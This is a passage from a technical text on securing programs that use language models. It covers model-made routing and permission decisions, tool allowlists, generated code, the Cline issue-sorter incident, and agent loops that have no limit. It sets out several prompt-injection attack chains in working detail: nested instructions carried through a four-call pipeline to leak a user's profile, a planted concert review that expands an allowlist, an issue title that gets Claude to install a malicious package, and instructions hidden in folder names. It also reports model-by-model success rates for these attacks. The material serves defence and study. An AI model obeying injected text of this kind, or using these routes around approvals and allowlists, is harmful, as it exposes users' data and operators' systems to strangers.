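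1. The first rewrites the user's request more clearly and returns it in a named JSON field.
2. The second picks a handler, or labels the request "not supported".
3. The third writes a workout plan in JSON, using only numbers that stand for exercises, sets and repetitions.
4. The fourth turns the plan into a friendly summary.

Ordinary injections failed. One asked for malware, and the model complied in the first call but left out the JSON that the next step needed, so the program stopped with an error. A tester who saw only the error would have recorded a failed attack. With another injection, the first call dropped most of the hostile text, and the router labelled the rest as unsupported.

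Capitella then nested the instructions so that each call's output carried the instructions for the next. The rewriting call passed on the hostile text unchanged, the router picked the workout handler, and the planning call added an extra field to its JSON. The text in that field controlled the summary. The summary prompt also contained the user's profile, so a variant made the summary include an image whose web address encoded the profile. When the user's browser fetched the image, it sent the user's name, age, height and weight to the attacker's server. The attack worked on somebody else only if they opened a link that the attacker had prepared.

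Extra calls make an attack harder but not impossible. If each of four calls passed on the instructions 80% of the time, independently, the whole attack would work 41% of the time. Capitella had also built the program, whereas an outsider would have to work out its stages from replies and error messages.

Strictly checking each reply's format would have stopped this attack at the third call. The program accepted the extra field, but a plan made only of numbers would have had almost no room for an instruction. The same check would not protect the routing call, because the workout handler's name is a valid label.

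The more important guard therefore belongs inside the branch, just before the dangerous operation. Suppose a shop checks a customer's identity before the router runs REFUND, and someone later lets the ORDERS handler call `refund` too. Refunds made through ORDERS then skip the check. If the check is inside `refund` itself, it runs before every refund, whichever label the model picked.

This guard can stop an action but can't start one that the program skipped. If a customer reports a stolen card and the router sends the message to OTHER, the handler that locks accounts never runs, and neither does any guard inside it. A developer who needs that action has to provide another way to trigger it, such as a button.

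Bad routing is often a small problem, though. Capitella reports that WithSecure usually rates the security risk as relatively low when a chatbot has no confidential data and can't take actions, because only the attacker sees the result. The company may still face an embarrassing screenshot or a large bill.

### Granting a permission

```python
if ask(f"May this customer see order {n}?\n\n{ticket.text}") == "yes":
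    show(db.order(n))
```

When a model decides on a permission, its answer replaces an authorisation check, the step where a program decides whether someone may do what they ask. The answer can also be a score, as in `if risk_score(ticket) < 30: approve(ticket)`. Whoever writes the ticket can influence the answer, and at worst a stranger gets whatever the check was protecting.

A better model would not solve this. The database records who owns an order, but the ticket contains only the customer's claim, and even a flawless model can't tell from the ticket alone whether that claim is true. The developer could add to the prompt that customer 41 has logged in and that the order belongs to customer 87, and a good model would then usually refuse. But by that point the program has both numbers and can compare them itself, exactly and with almost no computation.

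*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a case that Sumit Shah made public in November 2025. A customer-service chatbot took an order number from the user's message and passed it to a lookup function, which queried the database without checking who was asking. When asked for the contact details on an order, the chatbot gave out another customer's email address. It also gave shipping details for several orders at once. Order numbers had a fixed prefix and six digits, so there were at most a million, and nothing limited the number of requests. At one order per second, an attacker could have tried them all in under twelve days.

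This model became the access check by default because no other part of the program checked access, even though nobody had asked the model for a yes or no. The flaw is much older than chatbots, and a web form with the same lookup function behind it would leak the same data.

The remedy is to put a deterministic precondition, meaning a check in ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same facts, beside the model's verdict:

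```python
order = db.find_order(n, owner=session.customer_id)
if order and order.age_days <= 30 and not order.refunded:
    if ask_if_justified(order, ticket) == "yes":
        refund(order.id, order.total)
```

The customer's number again comes from the login. A "yes" from the model can't produce a payment that the outer conditions forbid, so the model can only block refunds that the shop would otherwise allow. If the conditions were joined with `or`, a "yes" from the model would produce a payment even when the database checks failed. Checking the outer conditions first also avoids a model call for an order that the shop can't refund.

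But a precondition covers only what the program can look up. The database doesn't record whether a vase was broken on arrival, so a customer with a recent order can still lie and get one refund. The precondition also relies on the login, which someone may have stolen.

Some developers write the precondition into the prompt and ask the model to enforce it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested this with TicketOracle, a web application they built for the test, in which a model answers questions about concerts by fetching web addresses. An administrative service on the same machine accepts only local requests. An outsider can't reach it directly, but the model can, because its fetches are local. Getting a server to send a request that the attacker couldn't send directly is called server-side request forgery. In one version of TicketOracle, the prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the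 model to refuse all others.

That prompt blocked every direct request for a forbidden address in all seven models tested. The researchers then planted a concert review saying that an administrative address was now on the permitted list, and had an innocent user ask what people thought of the concert. Llama 3.3 followed a planted review in 6 of 10 trials without the list in its prompt and in all 10 with it. GPT-oss 120B followed one in 5 trials without the list and in none with it. The other five models never did.

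The rise for Llama may be due to a better attack rather than to the list, because the researchers added text to the review to get round the list. The result does show that a reviewer could get a model to break the rule. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that ordinary code build the address from a concert identifier it has checked. A planted review can't alter that code, so the attack would have failed against all seven models.

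### Choosing a tool

```python
for call in reply.tool_calls:
    if on_allowlist(call) or user_approves(call):
        TOOLS[call.name](**call.args)
```

When a model chooses which tool to call, anyone whose text it reads may influence both the choice and the arguments. At worst, an attacker can use the most powerful tool available to the model. If that tool runs shell commands, the attacker may control the machine. The usual safeguard is to let calls on an allowlist run without approval and ask the user to approve all others.

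OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant, has supplied an unusual number of examples. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted 470 security advisories that people filed against it between 31 January and 15 April 2026. One of OpenClaw's flaws, CVE-2026-22175, shows how a model's choice and an ordinary bug combine. (CVE numbers identify publicly known flaws.) Xu and colleagues trace the path with a message that asks for the file where Linux keeps its users' password hashes:

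1. The attacker's message arrives and fills a placeholder in the prompt.
2. The model either replies in prose, which runs nothing, or emits a call to the `exec` tool with a shell command as its argument.
3. OpenClaw compares that command with its allowlist.
4. If the command matches, OpenClaw passes it to `spawn()`, a function that starts a new process. If not, OpenClaw asks the user.

The bug was in step 3. When a user approves a command "always", OpenClaw saves which program the user approved. Some programs, such as `nice`, only launch another program, and for those OpenClaw saved the inner one. According to GCVE's *GHSA-GWQP-86Q6-W47G* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's own advisory, it did not do this for BusyBox, a single program that bundles many Unix tools, including a shell. A user who chose "always" for one harmless shell command run through BusyBox therefore in effect approved all later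 ones.

The attack therefore needed an earlier approval of that kind, which most users had presumably never given. OpenClaw's advisory rates the flaw as moderate. *CVE-2026-22175 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), gives a score of 7.1 out of 10, or high, from the security company VulnCheck. Both ratings list no special requirements for the attack, which is odd because it needs an earlier approval and a model that produces the output the attacker wants.

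OpenClaw 2026.2.23 fixed the flaw by looking inside BusyBox commands and not saving an approval when a command was unclear. But OSV's *CVE-2026-43530* (2026) describes another flaw in BusyBox approvals that first affected that same version. Corgea's *OpenClaw* explains that the developers fixed this one in 2026.4.12 by no longer interpreting such commands and refusing to tie approvals to them. Between those two releases, they fixed a similar flaw involving a different launcher program, which OSV's *CVE-2026-41390* (2026) records. Corgea also lists a flaw in which OpenClaw on Linux and macOS ignored operators' limits on a program's arguments, so an allowed program could run with arguments that the operators had not allowed.

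Suwansathit and colleagues trace the original BusyBox flaw and two others from the same week to the assumption that a program can tell what a command will do by parsing its text. This assumption can fail when a shell joins two lines that the checker read separately, or when a program accepts shortened option names that are missing from the list of forbidden ones. They recommend a checker that interprets commands as the shell would. This would help, but the checker would have to reproduce the quirks of the shell and of every program it can start. A smaller tool is easier to guard. For example, a function called `restart_service` that accepts one of three names leaves almost nothing to misread, although an attacker can still use it to restart the wrong service.

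Asking a person to approve commands has limits too. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way of classifying AI agents, groups together four OpenClaw flaws in which the command that ran could differ from the one displayed for approval, so even reading every request carefully would not protect a user from them.

An attacker may even be able to change the allowlist, so the check is only as secure as the list itself. Suwansathit and colleagues show how three flaws in OpenClaw, each of which looks fairly minor alone, could be combined to do this. One tool let the model supply a server address, and OpenClaw would send its access token to that server. Whoever held the token could call a function that rewrote the list of approved programs, and the next command would then pass the check. The developers have fixed all three flaws.

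An attacker doesn't have to send a message, either. OpenClaw used to copy the name of the folder it was running in into its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives first. OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-27001, explains that someone who got OpenClaw to run in a folder whose name contained line breaks or invisible characters could use that name to insert instructions. This might lead to unintended tool calls or leaked data. The fix removes those characters, so text in a folder name can no longer start a new line and pass for a separate instruction. The name can still contain a sentence addressed to the model.

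Flaws like this one are a small part of the total. Suwansathit and colleagues assign 11 of the 470 advisories to the text the model reads and 77 to the checks on commands. More than half concern OpenClaw's network gateway and its links to messaging services, where most of the mistakes are familiar, such as identifying people by display names that anyone can copy.

A rule that blocks a tool blocks it whatever led the model to call it, so a successful injection lets the attacker do only what the rules already allow. The same researchers overstate the problem when they argue that injection leaves a policy "irrelevant without ever triggering it". Injection is still a problem because people install assistants like OpenClaw to get things done, and set rules that allow a lot.

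### Writing the code

```python
exec(ask(f"Write Python that answers this: {question}"))
cursor.execute(ask(f"Write SQL that answers this: {question}"))
```

The first line runs whatever Python the model writes. The second sends a database whatever query the model writes in SQL, the standard language for database queries. Anyone who can influence the prompt may be able to do whatever the program's account can do. There is no list of tools to inspect, because the model's reply is the code that runs.

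Xu and colleagues found 62 Python files that contained both a model call and a dangerous operation. Reviewers judged 22 of them to be vulnerable.

| Type of flaw | What the attacker influences | Files | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | Code that the program runs | 7 | 21 |
| SQL injection | A database query | 7 | 36 |
| Command injection | A shell command | 5 | 44 |
| Server-side request forgery | An address that the server fetches | 2 | 6 |
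| Unsafe deserialization | Data that can run code when the program loads it | 1 | 3 |

The 22 files are 35% of the sample, but that figure doesn't apply to all programs that use models, because Xu and colleagues drew a random tenth of their collection and kept only the files with a dangerous operation. Also, when one person runs a script on their own laptop, the only possible attacker may be that person.

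Some of these operations don't look like running code. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a program that passed a model's reply to Jinja2, a library for filling in page templates. Jinja2 evaluates any expression between double braces, so a reply containing the right expression could run commands on the server. A developer who searched the code for `exec` would have missed this vulnerability.

The standard defence against SQL injection is the prepared statement, which fixes the query in advance and lets users supply only values. That can't work when the model writes the query. In a study by Pedro and others that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian summarise, a chatbot's database account could read every table and run any kind of statement, so an outsider could ask in plain English for the whole table of users. The defence is to give the chatbot an account with read-only access to certain tables.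 That account can still leak everything in those tables, so a shop also has to limit it to the current customer's rows.

The usual safeguard for generated code is a sandbox, an isolated environment with few files and little network access. Its protection also depends on its settings. OpenClaw ran commands in Docker containers, a common kind of sandbox, but Suwansathit and colleagues found that it passed configuration to Docker without checking it. Until this was fixed, someone who could alter that configuration could give the container access to Docker's controls and use them to escape the container and reach the whole machine.

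### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool. On 21 December 2025 its developers set up an automatic job on GitHub, which hosts its code, to sort incoming bug reports, called issues. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the job ran Anthropic's Claude with shell access, and any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue. The job put the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt.

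The developers had restricted the job. It could read the repository but not change it, and it did not hold the credentials for publishing Cline. Adnan Khan, a security researcher who writes as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, found a way round this:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells the model to install a helper package before continuing.
2. The model runs the install command, and the package runs the attacker's own script, which the model never sees.
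3. The script fills the repository's cache, a store of reusable files, until GitHub discards the genuine entries, and then puts altered ones in their place.
4. That night, the job that publishes test releases loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code, this time with access to the publishing credentials.

Claude Opus 4.5 ran the install command in every attempt Khan made on a copy of the repository. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no useful answer until he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the job within 30 minutes and replaced its credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry where it distributes its command-line program. On 17 February someone used the token that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of that program, which stayed up for about eight hours.

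The only change in the unauthorised version was that it also installed OpenClaw. This was fairly harmless, and Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low. But the attacker could have used the same token to publish something much more harmful.

The attacker probably got in through the issue sorter, but this is not certain. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a newsletter commentary, presents it as fact. Khan, more cautiously, calls it the most obvious path. He had noticed signs of tampering with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and an anonymous emailer claimed on 10 February to hold working credentials. Khan's tests show that the path through the issue sorter was open to anyone with a GitHub account.

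Cline concludes that this arrangement "is functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Reading the job's settings and assuming the worst would have led to the same conclusion in December, before anyone wrote a hostile title. It would not have revealed the route through the cache, which depended on how GitHub shares files between jobs. The developers had limited the job's direct actions but overlooked that it could leave files in the cache for another job to use.

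Cline has since removed the sorter and says that any future automation will be read-only, without shell access. It has also stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials and replaced long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific publishing job. The last two changes would help even if an attacker took over a model again. A read-only sorter could still mislabel an issue, but that would do much less harm.

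### Newer models resist old attacks

Some of these threats have shrunk because models have become harder to fool. Xu and colleagues retried the attack from every closed report of prompt injection in OpenClaw's repository on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two models from 2025. Only six still worked. They credit the failure of the rest to safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

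That is good news, though hard to measure. Xu and colleagues don't give the number of reports they started with, so we can't calculate a rate from the six. Training is a plausible explanation but not the only one, because an attack written for one model may fail on another for reasons unrelated to safety.

A model's refusal can also be mistaken for the effect of a patch. For CVE-2026-22175, Xu and colleagues report that the model emitted the command before OpenClaw's patch and refused after it. But OpenClaw's advisory describes a change to the approval code, which runs only after the model has replied, so the patch shouldn't have affected the model's first response. The model may have been reacting to a blocked command, or its reply may have varied between runs.

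Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian likewise could not get techniques like those in the database study to work on newer models. Their tests on TicketOracle, without the list of permitted addresses in the prompt, show how far models differ. The figures are successful attacks out of ten:

| Model | Probe a network port | Leak user records | Delete a record | Trigger an action with no visible reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
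| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application's code was the same in every row. All seven models could reach the administrative service, but two never did in these tests.

A success rate measured on a set of attempts can't guarantee which paths a program will take, because a guarantee has to cover every message that anyone could send. Even for one fixed message, ten failed attempts out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes independent trials, but the researchers ran each set of ten in a single conversation, whereas a real attacker would start a new one each time. The trials were not independent, and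 Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as the same request was repeated.

A real attacker would also change the wording. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian deliberately did not tune their prompts to beat the stronger models, and Xu and colleagues retried attacks from old reports, so these tests measure resistance to known attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 refused all 40 direct requests in TicketOracle, yet the previous version, Opus 4.5, ran Khan's install command every time. The newer model may be better, but the requests also differed. Deleting a user's record through an administrative address looks like an attack, whereas coding assistants routinely install packages.

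The resistance also comes from the model, not the program. OpenClaw is designed to let users replace one company's model with another's without changing the rest of the program. If TicketOracle's owner switched from GPT-5.2 to Llama 3.3 to save money, the success rate for deleting a record would rise from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10, even though the code an analyst had reviewed would be the same.

Training is still worthwhile because it stops many careless attacks and reduces how often the other safeguards are needed. A low attack success rate is enough if the worst outcome is a wrong help page, but not if a public issue tracker is connected to a shell, because anyone can try as often as they like and may need to succeed only once.

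## What happens when the model decides when a loop ends?

Most loops give programmers a reason to believe they will stop. Programmers prove that a loop ends by finding a whole number that can't go below zero and that falls in every round. In a loop over a list of 40 orders, this can be the number of orders left. It starts at 40, so the loop runs at most 40 times, whatever else happens inside it.

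The support desk's agent loop has no such number. It begins with `while True` and ends only at branch 3, when a reply contains no tool calls. The length of `history` goes up each round, not down. If an attacker could pick every reply, the loop could run forever.

Ordinary programs also contain loops that end only when something outside them happens. Nobody can prove that `while input() != "quit"` will stop, because the user may never type "quit". But that loop does nothing until somebody types a line. An agent loop produces its own next input, since each reply leads to a tool call whose result goes into the next prompt. It can keep running unattended, and each round costs money.

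A closer comparison is a loop that checks a remote server every few seconds to see whether a job has finished. It also runs unattended and may never stop, so programmers routinely give it a timeout or a maximum number of attempts. Agent loops need the same limits, but these are easier to forget because the model usually ends the loop itself.

A weaker argument, from probability, needs a minimum chance that each round will be the last, and nobody can establish one for every input. If that chance were at least one in four, whatever had happened before, fewer than one run in a million would go past 50 rounds. But the model also reads its own earlier calls, so a model that has searched for the same thing five times may be more likely to do it a sixth time.

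Models sometimes get stuck repeating the same tool call. Moonshot AI's *How to Fix Repeated Tool Calls* advises developers to watch for identical calls that return nothing new, and to add a reminder to the prompt after three, five and eight repeats. These reminders may work, but they don't end the loop themselves.

### A loop in bisheng

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, found a loop of this kind in bisheng, an open-source project that can use models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This is a simplified version:

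```python
reason = None
while reason in (None, "tool_calls"):
    reply = call_model(messages)
    reason = reply.finish_reason
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if call.name == "$web_search":
            messages += [reply, tool_result(call)]
        else:
            break
return reply
```

The `finish_reason` field records why the model stopped writing. It is "tool_calls" if the model has called a tool and "stop" if it has finished its answer. When the model calls the web search tool, the program adds the call and a result to `messages`. The `while` condition is still true, so the program sends the longer history back to the model.

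The `break` leaves only the inner `for` loop. If the model asks for some other tool, the program skips the line that adds to `messages` and leaves the `for` loop. Because `reason` is still "tool_calls", it then sends the model the same messages again. They contain no sign that the request failed, so the model may well repeat it.

The sample code in Moonshot AI's *Use Kimi API's Internet Search Functionality* uses the same loop condition and also has no limit. But if the model calls an unknown tool, the code adds an error message to the history, so the model's next input is at least different.

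A loop makes sense here because, according to Moonshot AI's *Use Kimi API to Complete Tool Calls*, the company's models typically make more than one tool call, for example to search the web and then fetch the pages they found. With `$web_search`, an exchange usually takes two model calls, and bisheng's loop presumably ends after the second nearly every time. Hou and colleagues object that nothing in the function enforces this, because it has no timeout and no maximum number of calls or rounds.

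### What the extra rounds cost

A program like this resends the whole history in every round. If the first prompt has p tokens and each round adds a more, round k sends p + (k − 1)a tokens, and n rounds together send

`n·p + a·n(n − 1)/2`

The second term grows with the square of n, so doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the total. In an example from Moonshot AI, one web search added 13,046 tokens to the prompt. The following table is an illustration, not a measurement of bisheng. It assumes a 200-token question and 13,000 more tokens for each search, and ignores the model's own output.

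| Rounds | Tokens in the last prompt | Total tokens sent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13,200 | 13,400 |
| 10 | 117,200 | 587,000 |
| 20 | 247,200 | 2,474,000 |
| 50 | 637,200 | 15,935,000 |

The bill may grow more slowly than this. Anthropic's Agent SDK, for example, automatically caches the parts of a prompt that stay the same, which makes resending them cheaper.

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so a growing history eventually causes an error, and many supposedly infinite loops will end that way. Stopping this way is expensive. With a limit of one million tokens, the loop in the table would run for 77 rounds and send about 38 million tokens before the error. Some loops never reach the limit. Anthropic's SDK summarises older messages when space runs short, and bisheng's loop adds nothing to the history when the model calls an unknown tool.

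Extra rounds can also repeat actions, such as sending the same email or opening the same support ticket.

Attackers can make a loop run longer. In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted text in the material that agents retrieved so that the agents would judge their work incomplete. Across eight models, text tailored to the model and task made agents take 3.57 times as many steps on average, and up to 25 times as many. The attack was less effective on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, than on open-ended research. The tools were simulated and several of the models are now old, so the exact multiples may not hold for current agents.

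In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), a malicious tool server led agents to call the same tool repeatedly while still completing the user's task. The user gets a correct answer, so they may not notice the extra calls until the bill arrives. Limiting the length of each reply doesn't prevent this, because the attack increases the number of replies.

### Searching for loops without a limit

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan to find such loops before anyone runs the program. (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop".) Other analysers look for dangerous tools and commands, whereas IAL-Scan looks for repeated paths that cost money or accumulate data and have no effective limit. It works in six steps:

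1. It parses the project's Python files and records loops, recursive calls, model and tool calls, retries, exits and changes to stored data. For bisheng, it records an expensive model call, a growing history, and a loop condition that depends on the model's output.
2. It adds what the agent framework does behind the scenes. In LangGraph, for instance, a developer can create a loop by declaring an edge from the tool step back to the model step, without writing `while` anywhere. IAL-Scan has rules for eight frameworks that turn such declarations into possible steps, and that connect settings such as `max_turns` to the part of the program they limit.
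3. It combines these facts into an "Agentic Loop Dependence Graph". The nodes include loops, costly calls and growing data, and the edges show which of them can lead to which.
4. It searches the graph for cycles. It keeps those that the program can reach from an entry point and that involve agent actions, costly calls or growing data, and drops harmless ones such as paging through search results.
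5. It works out what decides whether each cycle continues, and whether any limit covers the whole repeated path.
6. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, reviews doubtful candidates. It can remove a candidate but can't add one.

The fifth step is why IAL-Scan does more than search for the words `max_turns`. Consider this invented example, in which a second model judges the first one's work:

```python
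while not judge_approves(draft):
    draft = run_agent(task, max_turns=10)
```

Each run of the agent inside the loop has a limit, but the judge can reject any number of drafts, so the total number of turns is unlimited. IAL-Scan counts a limit only if it restricts the cycle itself. It records the exit from bisheng's loop but doesn't count it as a limit, because that exit depends on the model.

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public Python repositories containing LLM agents. The first five steps produced 340 candidates, and the language model cut these to 74. Manual review confirmed 68 of the 74, in 47 projects, for a precision of 91.9%. The other six loops had limits that were hard to find, such as a default setting of three iterations.

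The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was a retry without a limit. In a project called LiteRAG, for example, the program asks a model for a plan and tries again whenever it can't parse the reply. Another 16 cases were tool-call loops. In one of them, a sample assistant published by NVIDIA, the program responds to an empty reply by adding a request for "a real output" to the history and calling the model again. Another 14 were conversations between several agents with no limit on turns.

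"Confirmed" here means that reviewers read the code and agreed that no strong limit covered the loop. Confirmation did not require seeing the loop run out of control, and some of the 68 may never do so in practice.

### What the scan misses

Precision is the share of reports that are correct. Recall, the share of real failures that a tool finds, is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of them. Hou and colleagues partly checked recall by giving the same job to a coding agent and to a language model that read files one at a time. The two flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan had not reported, and seven were real failures. Adding these to the 68 that IAL-Scan found gives 75 known failures, of which IAL-Scan found 91%.

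That is probably too favorable to IAL-Scan, because the comparison covered only the 264 projects in which it had already found at least one candidate. Nobody checked the remaining 6,285 projects in the same way, and the scan could have missed everything in them.

The last step, in which a model filters the candidates, is also unstable. The first five steps gave the same 340 candidates every time, but two more runs of GPT-5.5 on those candidates kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed failures. GPT-5.4-mini kept only 41. The original GPT-5.5 run may have discarded real failures too. A team with time to read all 340 reports could skip the last step.

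Hou and colleagues deliberately leave out loops that make no progress for reasons that aren't visible in the code. If an agent has a limit of 50 turns and uses all of them to look up the same order, IAL-Scan treats the loop as safely limited. It also covers only Python, and it may misjudge projects with their own schedulers or unusual stopping rules.

### Adding a limit

The basic fix is a counter. Here is the support desk's loop with a limit of ten turns:

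```python
for turn in range(10):
    reply = ask_with_tools(history, TOOLS)
    if not reply.tool_calls:
        send(ticket.customer_id, reply.text)
        break
    run_calls(reply.tool_calls, history)
else:
    pass_to_staff(ticket)
```

In Python, an `else` after a loop runs only if the loop finishes without reaching `break`, so a ticket that uses up its ten turns goes to a person. Each round now reduces the number of turns left, so the program makes at most ten model calls per ticket, whatever the model returns.

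More sophisticated stopping rules still need the counter. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes a loop that can stop early by comparing the meaning of drafts, which can save money on a typical run. But the proof that the loop always stops relies entirely on a maximum number of rounds.

A turn limit can't stop a loop if one of its turns never finishes. A tool that waits forever on a broken server will hang the program in its first turn, so model and tool calls need timeouts. A turn limit also doesn't restrict the number of tool calls. According to TanStack's reference page for its *maxIterations* setting, a single turn can contain many calls at once. A tool that costs money to run or changes something needs its own limit.

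A limit also doesn't help if the model stops too early. It may tell a customer that it has changed their address when it never called `change_address`. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, recommend letting a separate check, which the agent can't alter, decide whether the work is done. The shop could compare the address in its database with the one the customer asked for.

### Limits that developers omit or misplace

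Most frameworks offer limits, but many leave them off by default. LangChain's *max_iterations* sets a default of 15 steps for one kind of agent and warns that removing the limit could cause an infinite loop. Anthropic's SDK can limit turns and spending, and Docker's *Budget* can limit money, tokens and time, but none of these limits applies unless the developer sets it. *λ_A* (2026) found an explicit iteration limit in 86 of 663 agent configurations from GitHub. The others may still be limited, since some frameworks stop agents in other ways.

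The count toward a limit can also reset when the developer expects it to carry over. According to *strands.types.agent*, Strands Agents' limits on turns and tokens apply to one call of the agent, so a program that calls the agent in a loop gets a fresh allowance each time. In Anthropic's SDK, the turn count restarts for a message that was waiting when the limit was reached, but the spending total carries over.

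Bhardwaj and colleagues analyse a subtler version, in which a failed step can send work back to an earlier one. Suppose a testing step can return code to a writing step, and both steps get new attempts when it does. If each step has its own limit on such repairs, the code can keep passing between them without either limit running out. A single limit, R, on repairs in the whole run prevents this, provided nothing resets it. The total number of attempts is then at most R + 1 times the sum of the steps' own attempt limits. With two repairs and two steps of three attempts each, the maximum is 18 attempts.

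The counter must also survive a crash, so their software reads it from a saved log instead of memory. Even so, the three found six cases in their own work where someone had declared a limit but nothing enforced it.

Spending limits are usually less exact than turn limits. Anthropic's SDK has the cost of a response only after receiving it, so a run can exceed its budget by the price of that response, plus whatever any subagents spend before they stop. A gateway, a server that all model calls pass through, can enforce limits from outside the agent. With LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets*, the gateway counts the calls in each session and rejects any beyond the maximum. This can stop a loop that the developer overlooked, as long as every call has the right session label.

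Developers have to decide what happens when a loop reaches its turn limit. One developer complained in *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that reaching the limit stopped the agent and left no way to retrieve the work already done. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a handler that can return a prepared answer instead of an error.

When a LangGraph program reaches its step limit and fails, LangChain advises developers who didn't expect many steps to look for an infinite loop first. For complex programs, it suggests raising the limit, with 1,000 steps as its example. If the program does have an infinite loop, a higher limit only lets it run longer and cost more.

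## Can analysis estimate which inputs a model's output depends on?

Taint analysis stops at a model call because the call has no data-flow summary, which would list the inputs that can affect the reply. Researchers have built two tools to supply one. PRISM compares each input with the reply and labels how the input appears there, without examining the model's internals. Sightline uses those internals to measure how much the model draws on each input as it writes.

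For the support desk, a useful summary must record that the reply to "Is this refund justified?" depends on the ticket, although the word "yes" contains nothing the customer wrote. A tool that recognises only copied or reworded text would miss this dependence. A correct summary still covers only the step from the ticket to `answer`. The step from `answer` to `refund` is an implicit flow, so the analyst also needs a method that tracks implicit flows.

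### Labelling how an input shows up in the reply

Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, introduced a scheme of 24 labels for the relation between a placeholder's value and the reply. They later revised it to 25 labels and named it PRISM. The labels reflect how much of the value survives and what form the reply takes, which can be ordinary prose, a structured format such as JSON, or something a computer can run. Survival has five levels:

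| Level | What survives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The wording | The reply repeats "GDP of France" |
| 3 | The meaning | "Fix the login bug" becomes "Resolve the authentication issue" |
| 2 | The main points | A 500-word document becomes two sentences |
| 1 | A signal | A product review becomes the score "4" |
| 0 | Nothing visible | "You are a helpful assistant" leaves no trace |

The three language models first label each pair independently. They then receive one another's labels and may revise their own for up to three rounds, after which the majority label is used.

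A placeholder often has several labels, and PRISM cuts it from the summary only if all of them come from a list of four: the model ignored the value, lacked the context to use it, lacked the ability to use it, or refused the request. The ticket in the refund question would get the label "binary decision", so PRISM would keep it, just as it would keep a ticket that the reply quoted word for word. This rule cuts 7.0% of the pairs in the revised collection.

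The three models' labels agreed with a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa between models and people was 0.72. That is good for such a fuzzy judgement, but a mistaken "ignored" label can remove a real dependence, so Xu and colleagues claim that the summary is sound only if the labels are right.

### What a score of 81.7% measures

A security analyst wants to know whether a model's reply uses an input and whether that reply reaches a dangerous operation. Xu and colleagues tested both together on the 353 pairs of placeholder and dangerous operation whose dependence three reviewers had judged by hand. They used PRISM's labels to determine whether the reply used the input, and a language model that read the code to determine whether the reply reached the operation.

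| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Assume that every placeholder reaches every dangerous operation | 47.5% |
| Best result from a model judging directly, without the labels | 62.8% |
| PRISM's labels plus a model that checks the code | 81.7% |

F1 combines precision and recall as 2PR/(P + R). A score of 81.7% fits about 7 missed flows and 39 false alarms. The paper's discussion of errors gives 17 of each, which would make the score 84.5%, so the exact split is uncertain. Either count of false alarms is a large improvement on 243.

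Little of the improvement comes from the summary. The first version of the paper tested the labels alone, which removed 39 of the 243 false alarms and lost 2 of the 110 real flows, raising F1 from 47.5% to 51.2%. Adding the model that read the code raised F1 to 92.3%. Asking a model directly scored 77.9% in that version, and the revision lowered both figures but kept the gap between them. Most of the false alarms evidently came from replies that never reached the dangerous operation, which depends on ordinary code and not on whether the model used the input.

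Another test in the revised paper suggests that there is little code to remove. A backward slice is the set of lines that can affect a chosen point in a program, and programmers use it to narrow down where a bug might be. Across 295 Python files, leaving out the code behind unused placeholders shortened the slice by an average of 1.1%. Only 14 files had lines to remove, and their slices shrank by an average of 23.1%. Xu and colleagues checked all 70 removed lines by hand and found none that mattered.

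PRISM also got all twelve cases right when tested on the six OpenClaw flaws before and after the developers fixed each one. After the fixes, the label changed from "content expansion" to "ignored" for five attack texts and to "policy refusal" for the sixth.

This is weaker evidence than a perfect score suggests, and the small sample of twelve is only one reason. The BusyBox fix, for instance, changed the approval code and not the model call, so the label should have stayed the same. A better analysis would still have reported that the attacker's text can affect the reply, and would have added that the new check stops the command. The label "ignored" also describes what happened to one old attack text, and the next attacker will presumably write a different one.

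### Are yes-or-no answers safer?

The revised paper breaks the 353 pairs down by label. The reviewers judged that 4 of the 20 pairs labelled "binary decision" (20.0%) and 4 of the 26 labelled "category label" (15.4%) reached the dangerous operation. A developer could easily conclude that a model is fairly safe if it only answers yes or no, or only picks a category.

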